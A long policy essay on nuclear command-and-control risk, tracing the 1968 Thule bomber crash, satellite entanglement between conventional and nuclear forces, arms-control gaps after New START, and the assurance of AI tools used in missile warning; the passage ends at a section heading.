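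The two sides may mean different things by safe. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an insider's history of the laboratory that designed the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, suggests that weapons engineers were still working on one-point safety in 1967 and 1968. The Pentagon did not issue a numerical standard for it until two months after the crash. One-point safety also covers only one kind of accident. Fire can char a circuit board so that it conducts electricity, or melt solder that reconnects a broken circuit, and a stray current might then fire all the detonators together, which could produce the full yield. The Pentagon said after the crash that the bombs were unarmed, which gave some protection against this, but engineers at Sandia later found that safety switches could behave unpredictably in a fire. At Thule the fire began in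 the crew's cabin and the explosives went off on impact, so the bombs' circuits probably had little time to heat up before the crash destroyed them.

The accident record alone cannot establish that a full-scale nuclear explosion at Thule was very unlikely. Blair (2014) cites a document listing at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents from 1950 to 1968, including 32 serious accidents. None detonated at full scale. But even if each serious accident had carried a 9 per cent chance of a nuclear detonation, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of no detonation in all 32 (0.91^32 ≈ 0.05). The record is even weaker evidence about Thule because in many of the early accidents the nuclear capsule was not inside the bomb. The evidence that the risk was much lower than 9 per cent has to come from the physics and engineering of the bombs. These make a full-scale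 explosion at Thule look very unlikely, though "precluded" was too strong.

The effect on the base would also have depended on the size of the explosion. A bomb that failed to be one-point safe would normally produce far less than its full yield, and a small explosion seven and a half miles away might have left the base's communications intact. Even a one-megaton explosion might not have cut them off. Standard blast tables give a pressure of about 1 pound per square inch at that distance, enough to break windows and damage light structures but not to flatten a base, although electrical effects could have interrupted radio links. The danger would have been much greater if the aircraft had crashed on the base, which it had just flown over.

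It is also uncertain whether the bomb alarm was still operating. *Bomb Alarm Network*, a page on a Cold War history website, gives the system's working life as 1961 to 1967. NORAD's records show that the first date is wrong, at least for the full network, so the second may be wrong too. If the second date is right, the system that would have given the most specific evidence of a nuclear explosion had already shut down.

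The third channel's failure also had an explanation. Thule's controllers learned of the fire 17 minutes before the crash. The bomber's crew had no time to contact SAC, but the base could have reported the fire while its lines were still working. Sagan's scenario is most dangerous if that report did not get through in time.

Other sensors would have given commanders reasons for doubt. Soviet missiles aimed at Thule should have crossed the beams of the station's radar before they landed. Clear and Fylingdales would have kept operating, and the bomb alarms in American cities would have stayed green. But the United States had no operational satellites watching for Soviet launches until the early 1970s. Commanders could also have supposed that a submarine or saboteurs had destroyed the station to clear the way for missiles, which would explain the lack of radar tracks. They would then have expected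 the main attack within minutes.

In 1961 and 1962, commanders with alarming and incomplete information raised the alert and waited. They would probably have done the same in 1968. But a general alert carries its own risks. Soviet observers would have seen American bombers taking off and might have raised their own alert, which would have seemed to confirm the original warning. Fred Iklé, later under secretary of defence for policy, believed that a nuclear explosion at Thule would have brought the two countries very close to accidental war, though the weakest part of his argument is the assumption that there would have been a nuclear explosion.

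### What civilian leaders knew

Any president trying to interpret a disaster at Thule would have needed to know that an American bomber might be overhead. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had tried to end the airborne alert in 1966. The warning radars were working, missiles had made the bombers less necessary, and cancelling the flights would have saved $123 million a year. SAC and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, and they compromised on four bombers in the air each day. (Grant puts the reduction slightly earlier, before a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain, that January and dropped four hydrogen bombs.)

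SAC kept one of the four aircraft over Thule. According to Sagan, it did not tell the civilian authorities because it had decided they had no "need to know" such operational details. The map of alert routes that the president approved showed no flight near Thule. The White House would therefore have found it harder than SAC to imagine an accidental explosion there.

Declassified records qualify this account. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that publishes government documents, reports that the Pentagon had approved nuclear-armed flights over Greenland. Senior officials therefore knew of such flights in general, but Sagan's claim is about the continuous watch over Thule after the cut. A State Department (1968) cable sent six days after the crash said that armed overflights had been necessary "from time to time". But the National Security Archive's introduction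 to a State Department history of the accident notes that a B-52 had been over the station every hour of the day. The cable's wording may reflect diplomatic caution or ignorance of the mission.

Denmark, which governed Greenland, was also poorly informed. It publicly banned nuclear weapons from its territory, although a Danish prime minister had secretly acquiesced in American deployments in 1957. After the crash, Prime Minister Jens Otto Krag insisted that aircraft carrying nuclear weapons could not fly over Greenland, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The American embassy wanted the public to hear that the bomber had diverted to Thule in an emergency. Kristensen's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* calls this story a lie, because the flight's purpose was to circle Thule.

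### The dispute over redundancy

Sagan used Thule in a larger argument about whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely. He compared Perrow's normal accident theory with the work of the rival high-reliability theorists, who had studied aircraft carriers and other hazardous operations with good safety records. They attributed those records to leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, constant training, authority for staff close to the problem, and learning from mistakes. In the archives, Sagan found many more close calls with American nuclear weapons than their safety record suggested. The arsenal had looked like a strong case for high-reliability theory because it had never produced an accidental nuclear explosion.

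Sagan agreed with Perrow that backups add complexity, and he raised other objections. A backup can hide a fault by compensating for it, so nobody repairs the faulty part. People who feel protected may also take greater risks, or assume that a colleague has already checked. *On the Brink*, an essay in The American Scholar, describes an example from August 2007, when an Air Force crew unknowingly flew a B-52 with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under its wings. Nobody had checked what kind of missiles they were, because everyone assumed someone else would.

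Todd La Porte, a leading high-reliability theorist, answered Sagan in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994). He objected that his group had studied how some organisations achieved unusually good records and had never promised a formula that would prevent every accident. Defenders of redundancy can also point to false alarms that independent checks exposed. In 1961, the B-52 crew confirmed that Thule had not been attacked. In November 1979, when an exercise tape made a massive Soviet attack appear on screens at four command centres, officers checked radars and satellites that did not depend on the faulty display and ended the alert in six minutes.

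The 1979 alarm also supports Sagan. A test tape had caused a false warning at Moorestown in 1962, and seventeen years later the military was still running tests on equipment that might be in operational use. It built a separate testing site only after the second alarm. Sagan thought organisations learn slowly from such episodes because units protect their reputations and budgets, and secrecy prevents outsiders from correcting them.

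Thule shows that a safeguard can create a new path to disaster, but not that safeguards usually do more harm than good. Several lines failed together because they ran through one relay station in Colorado, and a separate channel was the right remedy. The B-52 endangered the base it was watching because SAC had combined the watch with its armed alert. An unarmed aircraft could have made the same report.

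Neither safety community had an obvious reason to consider the danger of a bomb exploding by accident beside the radar, although it concerned both. Weapon designers asked whether a bomb would explode in a crash and how far plutonium would spread, while the people who ran early warning asked how to use the radar to recognise an attack. An accidental explosion near the radar would have been far more dangerous than one over an empty stretch of ocean.

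### After the crash

Pentagon officials had wanted to end the airborne alert, and the Thule crash gave them the opportunity. SAC ordered the nuclear weapons off the aircraft the next day. It kept a contingency plan for raising the bombers' alert level in an emergency, which the National Security Archive's *Declassification at the Pentagon II* (2020) describes. SAC also continued its flights to monitor Thule. By December 1969 it had found that it could do this without nuclear weapons on board, and the crews stayed out of Greenland's airspace.

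Denmark and the United States spent four months negotiating a new secret agreement. National Security Archive (2025) records that it kept Greenland free of nuclear weapons in peacetime but allowed them in a defence emergency. The clean-up involved about 700 people and removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated snow, ice and water. One uranium component from the second stage of a bomb was never found.

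The accident also changed weapon design. Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who had briefed the Danes in Copenhagen, came to distrust the laboratories' claim that the odds of an accidental detonation were one in a million, because it was often unclear what the million referred to. In March 1968 he required the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in any single accident. If the explosives went off at one point, the chance of a nuclear yield equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT also had to be below one in a million.

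Sandia set up a department for weapon safety, which burned and crushed components to see how they failed. Its engineers developed electrical systems that would stay safe in a fire, and worked with the Los Alamos laboratory on explosives that were much harder to set off by accident. The first bombs with the new electrical protection entered service in 1976, and the first with both improvements in 1979. In the mid-1970s Sandia also identified four types of existing weapon that needed urgent review because of the risk of a nuclear detonation, according to the National Security Archive. Military officials resisted the cost and disruption of changing weapons that they considered safe, and some of the older designs stayed on alert until 1990.

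## Satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces

Strategic Air Command created a danger at Thule by giving one aircraft two jobs. Governments have similarly given satellites two jobs. The satellites that would report a nuclear attack on the United States, and some of those that would carry the president's orders in reply, also help American forces fight conventional wars. This sharing is a form of entanglement.

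### What the satellites do

Missile-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines with infrared sensors. The main American ones belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Six of them are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where each stays over the same region of the Earth. Other SBIRS sensors travel in long elliptical orbits that cover the far north. Satellites can detect a missile at launch, before it rises above a radar's horizon. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, so the satellites roughly double the fifteen minutes' notice that the Thule radar gave in the 1960s.

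The same sensors can detect short-range missiles on a battlefield. In the 1991 Gulf War, Air Force satellites built to watch Soviet missile fields detected Iraqi Scud launches. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, SBIRS can scan almost the whole Earth while watching a single theatre of war.

Regional and nuclear commanders need different things from a missile warning, according to a 2011 Strategic Command document that Hayes (2026) summarises in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. A newer document may have replaced it. Missiles in a regional war arrive so quickly that commanders there want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. The warning that goes to the president must be almost free of error, so operators seek confirmation from a second type of sensor, such as a radar.

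Protected communications satellites carry orders and conferences that must get through despite jamming and the effects of nuclear explosions. The United States uses six Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites in geostationary orbit for this. They connect the president with senior advisers and nuclear forces, and also serve conventional troops. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expects a new system to replace them during the 2030s.

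Conventional and nuclear forces share satellites largely to save money. A sensor that can detect an intercontinental missile can also detect a Scud at little extra cost, and hardened satellites are expensive to duplicate. In *For Better or for Worse*, James Acton (2019), a physicist who co-directs nuclear policy research at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, adds that cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American nuclear command system with fewer backups. He also expects new weapons to draw Russian and Chinese satellites into conventional war. Long-range gliding missiles fly too low for most warning radars to detect, so infrared satellites are the best way to detect their launch. If the United States deploys such missiles with conventional warheads, it will have a new reason to attack Russian and Chinese warning satellites that may previously have had only a nuclear role.

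### From the attacker's intention to the victim's reading

Suppose Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war around the Baltic, and American defences keep shooting down Russian missiles with the help of SBIRS satellites. Russian commanders disable the satellite that watches the front so that their conventional missiles can get through. They have no plan to use nuclear weapons. Acton calls this an incidental attack, because the damage to nuclear command is a by-product.

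If Russia disabled an American satellite that watches Russian nuclear missile fields and also supports conventional forces, American officers might be unable to tell which role Russia was targeting. Blinding the warning system is also something Russia might do just before a nuclear strike. The officers could therefore mistake a conventional attack for preparation for a nuclear one, which *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) calls "misinterpreted warning". This could happen even if the United States did not fear losing all its weapons.

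The American response could then frighten Russia. Washington might issue nuclear threats or raise its alert level. The first Trump administration's declared policy went further, threatening to consider nuclear use if an enemy attacked American nuclear command systems by non-nuclear means. Acton (2018) criticised this policy in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*. The threat was meant to protect those systems, but Acton thought it so disproportionate that an enemy might dismiss it as bluster.

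Even if American officials guessed Russia's intention correctly, they might escalate for another reason. The United States plans to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before launch and intercepting the rest. That requires working sensors and communications. Leaders who saw these failing might fear losing the option before the war turned nuclear, and act while they still could. Acton calls this the "damage-limitation window". In a preface he added later, he says he does not think such operations would work, because Russia and China would keep enough weapons to retaliate. Leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not realise how unlikely it was to succeed.

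If the United States attacked a Russian or Chinese satellite, the main danger would be crisis instability, the pressure on a state to use its weapons before it loses them. Either country could feel this pressure even if it misjudged American intentions or abilities. Acton thinks China may prepare to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, at least during a crisis. If it did, losing a warning satellite would be more frightening, because Chinese leaders might think they had only minutes to respond.

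How alarming a lost satellite should be depends on how often an enemy with no nuclear plans would attack one. In an illustrative calculation, the chance that a nuclear strike is imminent is 1 in 1,000 before the satellite fails, and an enemy preparing such a strike would disable the satellite with probability 0.9. If an enemy fighting only a conventional war would do so with probability 0.3, the chance of an imminent nuclear strike rises to about 0.3 per cent:

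0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.3) ≈ 0.003

If a conventional attacker would almost never touch such a satellite, say with probability 0.009, the chance that an attack on it precedes an imminent nuclear strike is about 9 per cent. An officer who does not know that the enemy has conventional reasons for the attack would therefore estimate a chance thirty times as high as an officer who does. This supports Acton's cheapest remedy, which is to teach military staffs on each side why the other might attack a shared system. Some danger would remain, because few people would feel safe with a 0.3 per cent chance of an imminent nuclear strike, and the starting probability would rise in a war.

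Interference through computer networks is harder to interpret. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) explains that spies and saboteurs may enter a network in the same way, and that finding out what malicious software does can take longer than a crisis allows. The software can also spread beyond its target, or a third country may have planted it. When the Moorestown radar crew reported a missile heading for Tampa in 1962, the alarm ended once the predicted time of impact had passed. A suspected cyberattack has no predicted time of impact that could end the alarm in this way, and a state could suspect one without any evidence except its enemy's reputation for skill.

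Fear that launch orders might not get through can weaken nuclear safety even in peacetime. Acton suggests that a government might remove the electronic locks on its weapons if it thought hackers could use them to block a valid order. It might also let junior officers launch without orders from the capital if communications failed. Either step would make unauthorised use easier.

### Viasat and the Russian bombers

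On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled a satellite internet network belonging to the American company Viasat. In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Wan (2026) considers the Ukrainian military's communications the probable target. The attackers broke into the ground network that managed customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory, but they did not damage the satellite.

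Several thousand customers in Ukraine lost service, as did tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon could no longer monitor about 5,800 wind turbines remotely, although the turbines kept generating electricity. The attack on the Ukrainian army's communications affected Germany's energy industry because both used the same commercial operator.

The attack on Viasat's network is good evidence that attacking a shared space system can have effects the attacker probably did not intend. It is weak evidence about nuclear escalation, because nobody has reported that the network carried nuclear orders. European governments and the United States blamed Russia but did not treat the damage as the start of an attack on NATO.

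In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spider Web struck airfields deep inside Russia with 117 drones. The main targets were long-range bombers that had been firing cruise missiles at Ukraine, and some of these bombers could also carry nuclear weapons. Wan cites an estimate that 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers were disabled, but it comes from the Russian website Pravda.ru and may be unreliable. Some Russian commentators suggested a nuclear response and some military bloggers demanded one, but the government did neither. Russia had revised its nuclear doctrine the previous year to cover aggression by a non-nuclear state supported by a nuclear-armed one.

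Russia lost part of its nuclear force to a conventional attack and did not escalate to nuclear use. Anyone who thinks that entanglement leads quickly to nuclear war has to explain this restraint. Russia may have held back partly because Ukraine's motive was obvious, since the aircraft it attacked had been bombing it. Russia also kept its land-based missiles and submarines, and could still see an incoming attack. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones had damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, a closer parallel to a warning satellite, and that did not lead to nuclear use either. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to fear a follow-up nuclear strike from Ukraine. Acton's mechanisms concern war between two nuclear-armed states, and neither case tests them under that condition.

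### From a few high satellites to many low ones

The Pentagon is buying missile-warning satellites in large numbers for low Earth orbit, a few hundred to about 2,000 kilometres up. In December 2025 the Space Force's Space Development Agency awarded contracts worth $3.5 billion for 72 of them, its largest order for the constellation so far, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Each satellite passes over a given place in minutes, and the next one then takes over. The new satellites can also follow a missile after its engine burns out, which SBIRS was not designed to do continuously. Missile defences need this tracking, so the new satellites tie early warning more closely to conventional fighting.

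Communications satellites, by contrast, are becoming less shared between nuclear and conventional forces. *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space* (Wilson and Rumbaugh, 2023) traces a series of Air Force decisions between 2017 and 2019 to put nuclear communications on one set of satellites and most conventional communications on another. It attributes the change more to procurement reforms and bureaucratic politics than to strategy. The decisions thus changed the risk of nuclear escalation, possibly for the better, although that was not their main purpose.

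Purchasing decisions could also increase the risk. Atlantic Council (2024) warned that buyers might neglect the requirements of nuclear command as they shift to large constellations. A satellite cheap enough to lose may be adequate for a conventional war but fail in the radiation from a nuclear explosion, when nuclear commanders would need it most.

Private companies add another source of uncertainty. They have long built satellites for the military, and now they also run them on its behalf. Ayala Arboleda, in *The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector*, concludes that this role is neither stabilising nor destabilising in itself but calls for much better governance and transparency. The paper cites a Russian official's warning in 2022 that civilian satellites might be legitimate military targets, and a Reuters report that Elon Musk ordered a shutdown of his company's Starlink service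 while Ukraine was retaking territory. Troops who lost their connection might have blamed Russian jamming. In an opinion article, *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, Shabbir (2026) argues that commercial systems are becoming part of nuclear command in several countries. Outsiders cannot easily establish how far this has gone, because governments keep the details secret.

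In 2024 American officials warned that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead into orbit. Russia denied this, then vetoed a United Nations Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The public evidence for the weapon consists mainly of these American statements. It is better known how a nuclear explosion in space damages satellites. The explosion fills the surrounding region with fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field traps, and satellites absorb radiation each time they pass through. Several satellites failed in the months after Starfish Prime, an American test in July 1962 that set off a 1.4-megaton explosion about 400 kilometres up.

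A weapon of this kind could destroy many satellites without targeting each one, which would make it attractive against a large constellation. It would also destroy satellites belonging to neutral countries and to Russia. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Conflict in Space Could Go Nuclear. It Doesn't Have To* (2026) predicts that it would wipe out GPS too. That would depend on the size and height of the explosion, since GPS satellites orbit at about 20,000 kilometres. Paul Dean, who directs nuclear policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, thinks Russia would be under pressure to use such a weapon early in a war, because the other side would try to destroy it. Garretson's *Resilience from Above* (2026) lists possible defences, such as draining the radiation left trapped in orbit, keeping hardened spare satellites in orbit and replacing some satellites with aircraft.

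On 14 September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told a conference that the United States "now has on-orbit space control weapons" to defend its forces, but would not say what they were. A Space Force spokesperson told ABC News that commanders could use the weapons for attack as well as defence (*Air Force secretary acknowledges the US has weapons in space*, 2026). Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which works on security and safety in orbit, thought Meink might mean jammers and worried that Russia and China would use the announcement to justify their own weapons (Smith, *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*, 2026).

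The announcement may deter attacks, as the Space Force hopes, but its vagueness makes the problem Acton describes harder to solve. If a Russian warning satellite fails during a crisis, Russian officers will know that American weapons are in orbit but not whether those weapons could have caused the failure.

### Who defends the system

Strategic Command was once responsible for cyber and space operations as well as nuclear forces. Cyber Command became a separate command in 2018, and US Space Command took over military operations in space in August 2019. In *Cross-domain Competition*, a think-tank brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Dwyer (2020) argues that these new boundaries may endanger the shared task of defending NC3, because separate organisations have to build equipment that works together while competing for money and authority. Dwyer also accepts that some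 boundaries are unavoidable and that they let people develop expertise.

If a warning satellite stopped responding in a crisis, Space Command would ask whether someone had attacked it, while Cyber Command would look for an intrusion. NORAD would have to judge whether missiles were on their way, and Strategic Command would advise the president on the nuclear response. A wrong answer from one could mislead the others. Wan points out that even parts of the same government may disagree about how threatening an action in space is, because there are few precedents. Dwyer's argument, though, is based on how organisations behave, not on a documented failure between these commands.

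In January 2026 the Secure World Foundation and the Carnegie Endowment held a meeting of nuclear, space security and commercial space experts. It was the first to bring the three groups together, according to *From Silos to Strategy* (Brett and Samson, 2026). Brett and Samson describe "a great deal of siloing" and report that channels between governments and satellite operators were very underdeveloped. Participants disagreed about what counts as acceptable behaviour and suggested developing common terminology. Some thought that assuming American superiority in each field might be creating blind spots.

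The organisers' claim to be first is difficult to check. Researchers had written about nuclear risks in space for years, and Acton works at one of the two host institutions, so some specialists already saw entanglement as a danger. But as with the frozen gas wells in Texas, publishing a warning had not brought together the people who would have to act on it.

### The satellites that New START protected

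New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also protected some satellites. Article X barred each country from interfering with the other's "national technical means of verification", meaning the satellites and other remote sensors used to check compliance. The two countries had made similar promises in arms control treaties since 1972.

The treaty, to which China was never a party, protected only systems that were verifying compliance with it. These clearly included satellites that photographed missile bases. A missile-warning satellite might have qualified if it recorded test launches, but a communications satellite had a much weaker claim. Wilson and Rumbaugh cite research showing that the American and Soviet governments had not defined "interference" with space systems during the Cold War.

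Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, so the two sides disagreed about Russia's obligations for the treaty's last three years. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which also ended its ban on interfering with satellites used to verify compliance.

Some legal protection remained:

- The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 has a similar ban on interference, but only for systems that verify its limit on underground nuclear tests.
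- A US-Soviet agreement of 1971 requires each side to notify the other at once of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or their communications, if this could create a risk of nuclear war. It does not forbid the interference.
- The Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit still applies. The treaty also requires consultation before activities that might cause harmful interference, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in space.
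- The United Nations Charter restricts the use of force everywhere, including in orbit. Once a war has begun, however, the laws of war generally allow attacks on military targets, and a satellite that supports conventional operations may be one.

None of these specifically bars a country from jamming a warning satellite or striking it with a conventional weapon. New START might not have prevented that in wartime either. Its expiry probably matters more in peacetime, when the ban gave each government a clear legal basis to object if the other tampered with its imaging satellites. *NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability* (Cleobury and Mennesson, 2025) proposes a pledge not to target nuclear command satellites, which would cover the systems New START largely left out.

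### Whether sharing deters attack

Sharing satellites between conventional and nuclear forces may make them safer. An enemy who knows that a communications satellite also carries nuclear orders has a strong reason not to attack it, and moving the conventional traffic to a separate satellite removes that reason. According to a 2021 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted by Wilson and Rumbaugh, separation could make conventional satellites more tempting targets, but it would also let an enemy who wanted to avoid nuclear war attack them without touching nuclear command. Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa, in a brief for the Atlantic Council (2021), are sceptical of the theory that entanglement leads to inadvertent escalation.

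No country has destroyed another's satellite in war. This is consistent with deterrence, but space powers have seldom fought each other directly, and debris from an attack could also hit the attacker's own satellites. The expectations of military specialists provide some evidence against deterrence. Russian and Chinese teams assessed entanglement for a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, and the Russian authors expected attacks on satellites even in a war without nuclear weapons. Acton likewise argues that Russia and China would have strong incentives to strike American early-warning systems in a conventional war. If they are right, sharing satellites between conventional and nuclear forces does not prevent attacks and makes them more dangerous.

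Putting nuclear and conventional roles on separate satellites also has a drawback. An attack on a satellite with only a nuclear role would be much stronger evidence of nuclear intentions, as in the 9 per cent case above. That should make a deliberate attack less likely, but a collision or technical fault could cause greater alarm.

### Whether numbers protect

Part of the argument for large constellations is that each satellite is a smaller share of the fleet. Losing one satellite out of six removes about 17 per cent of the fleet, while losing one out of 72 removes 1.4 per cent and leaves a small gap that moves with the orbit. An attacker would have to destroy many satellites to achieve much, and the victim would have time to see what was happening. An article from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2018) recommended spreading early warning across perhaps 20 or 30 small units.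 It criticised the Pentagon's plans for mostly replacing the existing satellites with newer versions.

Having many satellites helps most against weapons that destroy them one at a time. Low orbits are also easier to reach, and four countries have already hit their own satellites there in tests. In August 2026, General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said that ways to counter large low-orbit constellations were one of his top two priorities for 2029 to 2033 (Breaking Defense, 2026). He also wanted weapons that could destroy satellites as well as jam them. If the United States thinks it can defeat an enemy's constellation, it cannot assume its own will be safe.

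Large constellations also remain vulnerable to common-cause failure. A nuclear explosion could damage hundreds of satellites in similar orbits, and satellites from the same production line may share a faulty component or software flaw. Satellites in a constellation also depend on shared ground networks. The Viasat attackers cut off tens of thousands of users through the ground network, without tampering with a satellite.

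## AI systems that feed nuclear decisions

The Pentagon's new warning satellites will add to the data that analysts already struggle to examine in the half hour or less before a missile lands. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, invited companies to propose AI software to help analysts process it. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* describes a system that would merge video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. New data would have to appear on screen within five seconds, and ideally within two. Operators would get alerts with confidence scores, and the software could also send its results directly to automated command systems.

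The invitation does not mention nuclear warning, but nuclear and conventional commanders share many of the same sensors, and it is hard to tell where the nuclear command system ends. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and a far larger number of other networks and sensors feed into them or could.

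Specialists disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear decision-making. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports some work on protecting NC3 from cyberattack, but describes nuclear uses of AI as a low priority for the Pentagon, which is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* counts intelligence, targeting and cyber operations as part of the nuclear problem, because they affect how leaders interpret a warning. Both accounts can be accurate, because AI may reach nuclear decisions mainly through systems that are not labelled nuclear.

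### Two ways of establishing trust

Nuclear surety was developed for hardware. Engineers write down what a component must do and must never do, test it against those requirements, and then keep it unchanged. The one-in-a-million limit that Carl Walske set after the Thule crash is one such requirement. The US Air Force treats critical software similarly. A team independent of the developer searches the code for any path that could help arm or launch a weapon without authorization, and a later change to the code can reopen the certification.

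Nobody can write such a specification for a large AI model. Its behaviour comes from training on data, and no list of requirements covers every input it might receive. AI assurance therefore relies on testing a sample of the model's behaviour. Developers run evaluations, which measure performance on test cases, and hire red teams to try to make the system fail. They may assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. After release, they monitor the system for problems that the tests missed.

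Testing on samples cannot easily demonstrate the low failure rates that surety engineers are used to. If a system fails with probability p on each case, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So 10,000 tests without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300. At that rate, a warning system that assessed 1,000 ambiguous events a year could still make a serious error every three or four years. Demonstrating a rate below one in a million would take about three million realistic tests without a failure, and there has never been a nuclear missile attack to take examples from.

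### One warning tool under both methods

Suppose a command post installs an AI tool that ranks satellite infrared detections and radar tracks by how likely each is to be an attacking missile. The tool shows the ranking to an officer on a screen and is not connected to any weapon.

Surety reviewers would want to know whether the tool could send, block or alter a launch order, whether the installed version was the approved one, and who could change it. Once they established that the tool only gave advice, they might well conclude that it fell outside their certification. They could then rely on warning officers to catch its errors through their existing check against a second type of sensor.

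AI assessors would measure how often the tool missed a missile or promoted a false track. They would check that its confidence scores were calibrated, so that about nine in ten alerts marked "90 per cent" were real. A red team would try to fool it with decoys. The assessors would also worry that the test data did not reflect a crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to showing that AI is safe for nuclear tasks. In a crisis an enemy may move forces, jam sensors and launch conventional missiles at once, and the tool may not have been trained or tested on anything similar.

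Surety reviewers and AI assessors might not ask whether the second sensor still provides independent confirmation. Before the tool was introduced, a radar could contradict a satellite because the two used different physics and software. If one model now interprets both, a single error in the model can make them agree. The officer would see two confirmations with one cause, as commanders would have in Sagan's scenario at Thule. Surety reviewers could miss this because the tool is only advisory, and AI assessors because their tests measure the tool's accuracy, not its role in a warning procedure whose details are secret.

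There could also be no one responsible for disconnecting the tool. During a crisis, its maker may notice strange behaviour but not know what depends on the tool. The commander may know this but be unable to recognise the behaviour as strange.

The gap comes more from how each community defines its job than from any flaw in its methods. A thorough safety case could address whether the two sensors are independent if its writers had access to the warning procedure. Surety reviewers could review advisory software too, though they could not certify every network that might influence a president.

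### What governments have promised

The fear that machines will launch nuclear weapons has attracted much attention. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited AI in nuclear decision-making as one reason for moving its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, the closest it has ever been. Governments have responded with promises about human control, and the exact wording of those promises matters.

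Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. This principle covers how a decision is carried out after the president has made it, and the wording is "should not" instead of "shall not". The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* reproduces the passage but summarises it too broadly, as a directive that nuclear weapons must remain under "meaningful human control". AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the section's title as a "Sense of Congress", the term for a statement of opinion. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* confirms that the provision, which the advocacy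 group helped to develop, allows AI in early warning.

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had made a broader commitment to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment to warning and intelligence. But the review did not define which actions were critical, and as a policy document it does not bind later administrations.

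In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp consider China's public agreement a valuable first step. The affirmation was a political statement that did not define control or provide a way to check compliance. Chatham House describes the two presidents as having agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions, but they promised less than that, because a president who ordered a strike based on an AI assessment would still have controlled the decision.

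The 2026 summits produced broader language, but less of it was in writing. After the September meeting, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) recounts that when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would extend well beyond nuclear launch, but Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not find it in either side's written statements.

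These promises are valuable because they rule out, at least on paper, an automatic system that launches without a human order. Such a system could turn a single false alarm into a war. Even supporters of military AI mostly accept the limit. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, concludes that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

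They do much less to stop a human from relying on a machine. Al-Sibai reports in *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War* that deterrence specialists fear a "slippery slope" that could end with governments giving AI the power to launch, or with the people who hold that power depending on AI so heavily that they would launch on its advice. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that anyone has meaningful control if AI produces the assessments and no one has time to examine them.

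### The Chinese ship

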